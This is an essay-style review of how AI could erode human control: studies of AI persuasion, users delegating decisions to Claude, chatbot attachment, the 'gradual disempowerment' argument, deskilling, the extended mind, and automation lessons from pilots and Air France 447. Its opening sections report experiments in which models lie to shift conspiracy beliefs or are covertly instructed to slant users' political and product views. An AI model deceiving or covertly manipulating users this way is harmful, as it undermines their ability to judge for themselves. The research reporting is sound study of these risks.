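People who can judge an assistant's work well may still lose control if the assistant changes what they want done. They remain in control if they change their minds for a good reason. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

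In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the ones that argued for the conspiracy as more informative. Telling the models to use only accurate information greatly reduced their ability to mislead people.

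AI now persuades better than skilled people do in direct conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with experts including champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations. AI was reliably more persuasive, and raised almost three times as much real money for charity as the canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce quickly. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length.

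In such experiments people sit down to discuss the issue, which they seldom do in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, therefore built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks of this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

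The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to influence never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. But this rarity wasn't the only reason for its limited influence. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to bring up basic income received more than twice as many of these arguments, yet changed their minds no more than the others. Passing remarks are probably weak arguments. Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

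A determined company could try harder to persuade people than this. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions, kept them restrained, and did not train the model to persuade. Still, Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that despite the impressive experiments, there is no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside them.

These findings are more reassuring about elections than about shopping, because people seldom raise politics with a chatbot, but a household assistant that orders the groceries deals with brands all the time. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to present it favourably. That task moved opinion by about 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of eight weeks of remarks about basic income, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later.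 A covert slant seems to work better when users set out to discuss the slanted topic.

### Handing over personal decisions

Some users ask the assistant to decide for them without being persuaded to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, looked for this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. An AI model rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or take over actions that ought to express their own values.

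In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied messages with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait. The users appeared to send them almost unchanged. Other users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few users later regretted messages they had sent, saying things like "it wasn't me". Claude did what its users asked in all of these cases.

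Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or made things up, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, but that would still be about 76,000 a day for a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms. The researchers could seldom see what people did afterwards, so these rates mostly measure risk. Users also gave conversations with this potential for harm a thumbs-up more often than average. Training an assistant on users' approval may therefore teach it to take over more of their decisions.

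Emotional attachment can make an assistant hard to give up even when its user needs no help with any task. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who talked longer ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less social with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started on each measure. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot and the topics, and participants chose how long to talk, so people whose month was going badly may have talked more. The trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

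Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, came closer to isolating a cause. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it warmer or cooler towards its users, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions for a month of weekday conversations. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. Yet people who talked to the warm versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, and the sadness grew over the month. They were finding the conversations harder to give up even as they got less out of them. The month of use brought no discernible benefit to their mental or social health.

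Other evidence is milder. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and the word games were more habit-forming. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship to less human contact and, through that, to lower well-being, but *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) notes that people with smaller social circles are more likely to seek a chatbot's company in the first place. Attachment seems to depend a good deal on the user and on how warm the developer makes the assistant, so heavy emotional dependence is a real risk for some people but unlikely for most.

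### When institutions stop needing people

Suppose that everyone keeps a clear head and every AI does as it is told. People in general might still lose their influence, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, though nothing guarantees that they will.
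2. Two things keep them doing so. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to run.
3. As machines replace that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something that is bad for people, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
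6. People could end up permanently unable to influence how society runs, or even to secure what they need to live.

The second step is the least familiar, because no society has ever been able to do without its people. A government funded by income tax needs a population that is healthy and educated enough to earn. A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers willing to do it. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building, which obedient machines would have done. An AI that never refuses an order gives more power to whoever commands it and removes a safeguard that everyone else had.

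Governments funded by oil instead of taxes give some idea of what could follow. Many of them have given little attention to their citizens, whose work they hardly need. But Norway was already an established democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

Nobody has to plan this. A firm replaces an expensive worker with a cheap machine, and its competitors do the same. Kulveit and colleagues also expect human oversight to weaken in business and government, because people can't keep up with what the machines produce. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest an earlier stage, in which people compete against teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, and their human members leave the value judgments to the AI, work may drift away from human values even while people still hold the jobs.

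The economist Tyler Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* that humans were never in control. He argues that any individual already has almost no bargaining power if society unites against them, but that societies hardly ever do. He sees no reason why AIs should unite either, since American and Chinese systems are unlikely to conspire with each other. He predicts "checks and balances forever" and expects AI to be widely distributed, with many human owners.

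The argument requires no deliberate action by AI, so the point about conspiracy misses it. Tractors replaced horses and mules without any conspiracy, and their number in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. Cowen's point about ownership is stronger, because horses could not own tractors or vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that each of these protections depends on the others. Owners need a state that enforces their claims, but the state may come to need its citizens less. Voters could correct the state, but they form their opinions in a culture that machines increasingly produce. If the economy, the state and culture all come to need people less at the same time, people cannot rely on any one of them to repair the others.

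That answer shows that the safeguards could fail together, but it doesn't show that they will. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, yet they have a lot of political influence. But they live among working people who expect to grow old themselves and whose taxes often pay the pensions. A whole population that nobody needed would have no such allies. Still, the example of pensioners suggests that people can keep their rights after they stop being useful, at least if they secured those rights in time.

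Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument counts only feedback that makes things worse. Throughout history, people have often noticed what was happening to their society, organised, fought back and changed course. The forecast leaves this out and has a whole society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. This is a fair reason to be less confident in the forecast. But strikes, tax revolts and mutinies work because somebody needs the strikers, taxpayers and soldiers, so resistance is likely to succeed only if it comes while people are still needed.

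Other critics doubt the first step, that present institutions serve people fairly well. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions and found that the views of average Americans had almost no independent effect on what the government did, after accounting for the views of the rich and of organised interests. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that today's systems serve people to some degree and that AI threatens this, and their argument holds with that weaker premise. But if the critics are right, a remedy is harder to achieve, because institutions that already respond poorly to the public are less likely to correct themselves.

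### Whether people have to lose skill first

Only blind approval depends on what people are able to do, and it can happen without anyone losing a skill. The landowner had forgotten how to farm, but the mortgage employees had no time to read, and the machine's work can become too difficult for even an expert to check.

Manipulation, attachment and the habit of handing over decisions can affect people whose abilities are intact. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who cares about a local forest but is short of time, and has an AI write their comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates their view, they have lost some control over a public decision, even though they could have written it themselves. The researchers don't count forgetting how to navigate by the stars as disempowering for someone who has satellite navigation, because people don't need that skill to act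 on their values. Losing the skill would still matter under the stricter test of whether people can do without the machine, for example on a boat whose receiver had failed.

Institutions can stop needing people even if their skills haven't declined. An excellent accountant may lose work to software that does it for a hundredth of the price. Practice would keep the accountant able to check the software, but it wouldn't give the firm a reason to pay for the checking.

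## When reliance on a tool is a loss of ability

A translator who lets a program draft a routine letter is relying on it. She uses its output in place of her own work but could still write the letter herself. A tourist who knows no Japanese and can order dinner only by holding up a translation app is dependent on it. Dependence is reliance by someone who can't do the task acceptably without the tool, whether they lost the ability or never had it. Neither the translator nor the tourist has lost any ability.

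Medical educators now use three words for the ways a tool can harm skill. Deskilling is the fading of a skill for lack of practice. A translator who spends ten years correcting machine drafts may struggle to translate from a blank page. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start, as when a student of Japanese puts every piece of homework through a translation program and finishes the course unable to write a paragraph. Mis-skilling is learning the tool's errors. A student may pick up a phrase from the program that no Japanese speaker would use, and go on using it for years.

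Some of these harms are harder to notice than others. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI as Teammate* that deskilling shows up as a drop from earlier performance, but someone who never had the skill has no earlier performance to compare with. They suspect that mis-skilling is dangerous because it looks like learning, and they note that unlearning something wrong is harder than learning from scratch. In medicine, they find direct evidence of deskilling and mis-skilling, but none yet of never-skilling among trainees.

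All of this evidence is thin. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports that few data exist and that studies often seem to contradict each other. AI researchers have hardly studied deskilling. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the leading AI conferences, about 18,000 of them in 2025 alone, and found none on the subject.

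### Skill that managers take out of a job

The word "deskilling" first became well known through Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argued instead that managers deliberately remove skill from work. Braverman, a former coppersmith, wrote that they study how skilled workers do a job, move the planning and judgment to an office, and leave simple steps for lower-paid workers to do under closer control.

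Machine tools were one of his examples. A machinist reads the drawing, chooses the cutting speed and guides the tool. Then the firm buys a machine that runs from a program, a programmer in the office makes those choices, and the machinist loads the metal. At first the machinist still has his skill, but his job no longer needs it. The skill may fade over the following years, and the next person the firm hires may never acquire it.

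Skill can also fade with no manager involved, as it might for a translator who works for herself, so evidence of one kind of loss is not evidence of the other. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) confuses the two when it presents signs of skill erosion among people who used AI to solve problems as support for Braverman's concerns. The remedies also differ, since regular practice would help the translator but the machinist needs a say in how the firm divides the work.

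### The case that nothing is lost

*The extended mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is the starting point for the philosophical case against worrying about reliance on tools. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and that the notebook is part of his mind. If they are right, a person who moves knowledge from the brain to a notebook still has it.

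They name four features that make this plausible:

- Otto rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted it at some point in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition is necessary. One objection is that a real mind must be able to work without external aids. Clark and Chalmers reply that brains also lose abilities temporarily, for example during sleep or intoxication. In their view, the resource matters because it is generally there when the person needs it.

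Clark applied the idea to generative AI in 2025. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued that AI systems can in principle become parts of a person's thinking, but that people then need "extended cognitive hygiene", the habit of thinking critically about what they let AI do for them. *Doom Researching* gives examples of increasing reliance on AI, from a researcher who has it look up a reference, to one who reads its summary instead of the literature, to one who lets it determine which questions matter. New Scientist reports that Clark considers handing mental work to tools neither good nor bad in itself, though he worries that power cuts or cyberattacks could make online services unavailable.

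Chatbots fit poorly with the original conditions for counting a tool as part of someone's mind. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but a sensible person checks a chatbot. A careful user therefore only consults a chatbot, and the user who comes closest to having it as part of their mind is the one who believes everything it produces. Otto also wrote every entry himself, whereas a chatbot supplies claims that its user has never considered.

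In another of Clark and Chalmers's examples, Otto's twin mistakenly writes 51st Street in his notebook and later walks to the wrong street. On their view, the mistake in his notebook is a false belief he holds. If an AI became part of someone's mind in this way, its errors would become that person's errors.

### The case that understanding cannot be handed over

The oldest surviving argument on the other side is in Plato's *Phaedrus* (available in English from the Perseus digital library). Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to Thamus, the king of Egypt, as an elixir of memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that it will do the opposite. People will rely on written marks instead of practising their memory, and they will read a great deal without instruction and so appear wise when they are not.

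Thamus predicts that writing will cause two losses. The first is deskilling, and he was probably right that people who can write things down memorise less, though most readers think the exchange was worth it. His second prediction, that people will mistake having read something for understanding it, is harder to dismiss. Socrates adds that written words cannot answer questions and only repeat themselves. That objection doesn't apply to a chatbot, which will keep explaining for as long as anyone asks.

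Some modern philosophers defend a more exact version of the second complaint, arguing that one person can pass on knowledge by telling, but not understanding. Hazlett sets out and criticises this view in *Understanding and Testimony*. Suppose someone learns that a house burned down because of faulty wiring, but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. They know the cause, yet it seems odd to say they understand the fire. Understanding brings the ability to explain, to draw conclusions about similar cases and to work out what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, each person has to gain these abilities through their own practice.

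Hazlett thinks the argument proves too much, because a person who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing on a scrap of it understands at once what happened, without any practice. Explaining also involves more than telling, since a good explanation uses comparisons and invites questions, and it can give a listener the speaker's understanding. *Testifying Understanding* (2015) adds that experts can come to understand something complex just by being told it, if it is easy for them.

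These replies refute the claim that understanding can never be handed over, but people still have a good reason to keep their skills. How much they can understand from an explanation depends on what they already know. A radiologist may need only one sentence to see why a shadow on a scan is harmless, while the patient has to take the same sentence on trust. People who let their knowledge fade will therefore understand less from AI's explanations.

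The form of the help matters too. In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) imagines a pupil who sees flamingos on Lake Constance and thinks they escaped from a zoo. A good teacher works out that the pupil believes the lake is too cold for wild flamingos, and points out that the two of them are in shirts in mid-November. Just answering "climate change" would be equally accurate, but the pupil might not connect it with anything.

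### Five skills that people hand to machines

Clark and Chalmers's view that a tool can be part of a person's memory is easiest to defend for phone numbers that people have forgotten but keep in their phones. The phone's owner saved the number, can find it in seconds and calls it without checking it. There is also nothing to understand in a phone number, so the owner loses no understanding by forgetting it.

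A calculator does nearly as well. Clark and Chalmers mention an engineer who always has a slide rule hanging from his belt, and ask what would follow if people always carried calculators, as they now do. But a calculator's arithmetic is more reliable than its user's typing. Someone who enters 19 × 210 instead of 19 × 21 gets 3,990, and needs some feeling for numbers to see that the answer should be about 400. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* reports that fears in the 1960s that calculators would ruin children's mathematics proved unfounded because schools adapted to preserve the core skills.

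Whether relying on a tool to find one's way is a loss of ability depends on who is travelling. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) treats a metro map that a visitor uses for a few days as much less closely tied to the visitor's thinking than Otto's notebook is to his. The visitor has little reason to learn the city. But a resident can follow a satnav for years without learning how the streets fit together, and so may not notice when it heads for a street of the same name across town.

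A doctor who automatically accepts an AI's findings on a medical scan relies on the AI as Otto relies on his notebook, and so can't catch its errors. To catch them, the doctor has to examine the scan independently and treat the AI's findings as someone else's opinion.

The idea of the extended mind is least reassuring when people rely on AI to judge political arguments. A voter who accepts an AI's verdict that rent control discourages building can repeat it, but may not know whether it holds in a city where the council builds most of the housing. It also matters that the judgment is the voter's own, because an election is supposed to add up many separate opinions. If millions of voters take theirs from the same assistant, their votes repeat one opinion.

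### When a lost skill matters

Otto's notebook serves him well because it is nearly always there, it is usually right and it belongs to him. Losing a skill matters when one of these things isn't true of the tool that replaces it, or when the skill did more for its owner than produce answers. That gives five conditions, and any one of them can be enough:

1. The tool can fail, or somebody can withdraw it.
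2. People need the skill to check the tool.
3. People build other skills on it.
4. People value the skill for itself.
5. Someone else controls access to the tool.

The fifth condition can do harm even while the tool works perfectly, because whoever controls the tool can raise its price or change how it behaves. The idea of the extended mind makes this more worrying. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies this to companies that restrict an AI people use to reason, and argues that they owe a justification in proportion to what they cut off. If an assistant is part of its user's mind, its maker can alter part of that mind overnight, whereas someone would have to get hold of Otto's notebook to do the same to him.

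| Skill | Can the tool fail when it matters? | Do people need the skill to check the tool? | Do other skills build on it? | Do people value it for itself? | Does someone else control the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering phone numbers | Yes | No | No | Hardly | Sometimes |
| Mental arithmetic | Rarely | Yes, for rough size | Yes, such as algebra | Some do | No |
| Finding one's way | Yes | Yes | A few | Some do | Yes |
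| Reading a scan | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as planning surgery | Mostly for its results | Yes |
| Judging a political argument | Yes | Yes | Yes, such as making one's own case | Many do | Yes |

Even when reliance on a tool meets a condition for loss of ability, what to do about it depends on how hard the loss is to guard against and how much harm it could do. A person whose phone battery dies needs one or two numbers, which they can keep on a card in their wallet. Keeping radiologists good at reading scans unaided takes years of training and paid time, but an undetected tumour does far more harm than a missed call.

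### Who should decide which skills may go

Thamus tells Theuth that the person who invents an art isn't the one to judge whether it helps or harms its users. That is still a good rule, since inventors are fond of their inventions and companies also profit from theirs. In *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, Belshaw (2026) reads Braverman as also asking who gets to decide. Belshaw would call it "unlearning" when people choose to drop a skill they no longer value, such as long division, but sees it as entirely different when management automates part of someone's job without their consent.

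Consent is a good test when the person who gives up the skill also bears the loss. A radiologist's consent is not enough because patients bear much of the loss, so hospitals, professional bodies and patients should also have a say. A beginner's consent is not enough either, because beginners can't yet tell what a skill is worth or how much of it they have. Tsim and colleagues cite a study of 157 first-year medical students in which 95–98% overestimated their own performance with simulated patients. Some skills also matter to society even if most individuals can do without them. Most drivers don't need to read a map, for example, but some people should know how in case satellite navigation fails.

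The physician Samir Grover thinks some never-skilling is almost certain, because insisting on manual work is inefficient when a safe, regulated machine can do it. He wants medical schools to decide which skills to let go, which to keep at a safe minimum and which new ones to add. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes how people can lose a skill without making such a decision. They may always hand over the same narrow task first, because that frees the most attention, until they have lost the skill to do it themselves.

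### What "intellectually capable" could mean

A person can be capable in at least four senses. They can do a task, check someone else's work on it, choose which goals are worth pursuing, or learn something new when circumstances change. Someone can have one of these abilities without another, but not always. A film critic may judge films well without being able to make one, but a doctor can hardly check a colleague's reading of a scan without being able to read it.

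Four abilities affect whether AI stays subordinate to people: doing the work, checking it, choosing goals and learning. If people can't choose goals, the AI has no goals of theirs to serve. The ability to learn lets them recover the other three. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* sets a similar standard for doctors, who should remain able to explain, challenge and correct an AI's output and to carry on safely without it.

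Most studies of skill measure unaided performance, or how well people do a task after researchers take the tool away. This directly tests only whether they can do the task. It shows whether they can check the tool only if the task also includes some of the tool's wrong answers, and it shows almost nothing about how they choose goals. A low score can also make a loss look more permanent than it is, because the skill may return with a little practice. The memory researcher Hermann Ebbinghaus reported in 1885 that he relearned forgotten lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them.

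Clark and Chalmers would object to testing people without their tools. They compare taking away a tool that is part of someone's thinking to removing part of the brain, so testing Otto without his notebook would be like testing Inga with some of her memory switched off. But testing people only with the tool hides what they contribute. Tsim and colleagues describe a junior doctor whose AI-written note was flawless but who struggled to explain the reasoning behind it. An unaided test is fair when people may have to manage alone, as pilots do when an autopilot disconnects. A doctor who will always have the AI but must catch its mistakes is better tested on scans that the AI has misread.

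## What earlier automation did to human skill

Automation takes practice away from people who still hold the job, so its effect on them depends on which skills go unused and for how long. Someone who learned to ride a bicycle as a child can usually still ride one after twenty years without practice, but may remember little chemistry five years after passing an exam in it.

### How fast skills fade

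Most jobs need motor, procedural and reasoning skills. Motor skill is control of movement, as in steering a car. Procedural skill is knowing which steps to take and in what order, as in starting up a boiler. Reasoning skill is working out what is happening and what to do about it, as in finding out why the boiler has stopped.

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising it and later took a test. On average, people lost about 0.75 standard deviations on physical tasks and 1.15 on cognitive tasks. If newly trained people averaged 70 points on a test and about two thirds of them scored between 60 and 80, those losses would be about 7.5 and 11.5 points. Losses were about three times larger for accuracy than for speed, so someone out of practice may still work quickly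 while making more mistakes.

People generally lost more skill after longer gaps, from almost nothing within a day to about 1.3 standard deviations after more than a year. But they lost more after gaps of one to seven days than after one to three months, presumably because different studies used different tasks. The figure for gaps of over a year comes from only three results, while half of all the results come from gaps of a week or less.

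*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a much larger review of 1,344 results from 457 reports, gives a better idea of the timing. Without practice, people lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. The review covers only procedures that involve movement, so it can't show how fast pure reasoning fades. Losses may be smaller for skills that people learn for work. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations across 111 results, though skills faded more for tasks with greater cognitive demands.

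Flying needs all three kinds of skill, so it is a good place to compare them. In a classic study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the trainees could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising when something was wrong. The rules for pilots came to reflect this difference. They let a pilot fly alone in clear weather after almost two years without flying, but allowed instrument flying only if the gap was six months or less.

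In all of these studies, people stopped practising completely. Workers with an automated tool usually still do part of the job, and many of them had years of practice before the tool arrived. The figures are therefore close to the worst case.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but people still have to do whatever can't be automated. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this is a bad way to divide the work. The machine handles the routine cases that gave people practice, and people are left with the rare, hard cases, where they need that practice most.

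Bainbridge's main example was the operator of an industrial plant. When an experienced operator changes the output, it moves smoothly to the new level after a few adjustments. A beginner overshoots, then corrects too far, so the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine make these adjustments may have become a beginner again. Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so they have to do something unusual and do it well. An operator who is out of practice can't be sure whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy handling.

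Automation also weakens operators' knowledge of the plant. They learn how it behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. To take over, they also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over because an alarm has just gone off doesn't have time.

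The first people to supervise an automated plant had often run it by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. Similarly, the senior programmers who review AI-written code at software companies today learned their trade by writing code themselves. A company could therefore automate successfully for years before it had to depend on reviewers without that experience.

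Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice from the job. This is a problem for an employer who bought the system to save money on skilled labour. Such systems can also be unpleasant to operate. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators switching the process back to manual.

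### Why people stop checking

Supervising a machine means watching for things that rarely happen, which people are bad at. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

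Automation complacency means checking an automated system less carefully because it is usually right. The psychologist Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues demonstrated it in 1993 by having people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a program monitored the engine gauges for faults. People caught 82% of the faults the program missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. People whose only task was to watch the gauges did well in both cases.

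Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that people become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, that this affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. People advised by an imperfect system also make two kinds of mistake. They miss problems that it fails to point out, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. Training, instructions and working in teams did not prevent these mistakes.

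Complacency is different from deskilling. A complacent supervisor may know what a fault looks like but not be watching for one, in which case practice at the task won't help much. But complacency can lead to deskilling, because someone who stops following what the machine does also stops thinking through the task.

Employers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than people do, and then ask a person to check those decisions. Bainbridge also argued that even a skilled, attentive person can't check a calculation in real time if it takes more into account than they can. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

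### What pilots keep and what they lose

Casner and colleagues tested whether automation had affected pilots as Bainbridge feared. They put 16 working airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about five hours. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation and scored how well each pilot coped. A second pilot followed their orders but did not point out mistakes.

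The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well. They almost never strayed off course, even though only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots which way to steer turned off. Flying by hand, they missed about 10% of their assigned altitudes on the way to the airport, compared with 2% on autopilot, but with so few pilots the difference could have been chance.

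The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer. All of them had learned to do this with radio beacons, but none still practised it.

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tuning in the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final course to the runway | 4 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to give up the landing | 7 of 16 |
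| Staying above the minimum height | 3 of 16 |
| Flying the right heading after giving up the landing | 6 of 16 |

The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they failed to keep track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant navigation error.

The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify a faulty instrument, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong. But when one altimeter gave false readings, five of the 16 did not look at the others, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 pilots followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots sorted this out after no more than two warnings, but the others had between four and thirteen.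 Those who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because their training covered only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors. The researchers suggest that these pilots had fallen out of the habit of following the flight while the computer navigated. If that is right, pilots can keep their skills by following along, without touching the controls. But these pilots may just be more distractible, and would have made more errors anyway. The study also has no earlier scores for the pilots, so it can't show how much skill they had lost.

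Other studies suggest that hand-flying skill also fades, though less dramatically. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, had 66 Boeing 737 pilots fly a simulated approach with one engine out and no autopilot. Examiners rated 22% of them tolerable but notably weak. Pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the previous month held their airspeed more steadily, but total flying hours made no difference. Ebbatson checked more than 70 measures of performance, so a few would have correlated with recent practice by chance, but 12 did, all in the expected direction. Among the pilots, 77% believed that automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse.

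*Flying the Needles* (2016) compared 126 randomly selected airline pilots on short-haul and long-haul routes. The long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew a manual approach less accurately, and recent practice again predicted performance better than total experience. Pilots who like flying by hand may both practise more and fly better, so neither study proves that practice caused the better performance. But the results agree with the research on skill decay and give little support to the idea that a long career protects an unused skill.

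### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigators, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the captain was out of the cockpit. The airspeed readings stopped agreeing and the autopilot disconnected. The two copilots then made control movements that destabilised the aircraft, and did not connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that situation. They never recognised that they had entered a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

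This is close to the situation Bainbridge described, in which a machine hands over control at the worst possible moment. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, neither copilot had been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Airliners normally cruise on autopilot, so they had little chance to learn it at work. The investigators did not find that the copilots had lost a skill they once had, so the crash is a better example of never-skilling than of deskilling.

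The Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Air France crash in Atlantic blames pilots, training* (2012) reports that the instrument failure left the copilots "completely surprised". The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* reports that the investigators wanted instructors to surprise trainees. In Casner and colleagues' experiment, most of the experienced pilots also followed false airspeed readings into a stall warning, which suggests that the two copilots were not unusually bad pilots.

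A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France over the 2009 crash in 2023, but an appeals court convicted both of manslaughter in May 2026. Prosecutors had pointed to poor training and a failure to follow up earlier sensor faults (Insurance Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash*, 2026). The appeals court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" (Arab News, *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*), and both said they would appeal. On this view, the two pilots' apparent lack of skill was largely a failure by the organisations that trained and equipped them.

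### Satellite navigation

Like some pilots, drivers who follow a satnav let a computer navigate. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes for *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). Those who had used satnav more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, spatial memory had declined most in those who had used satnav most in the meantime.

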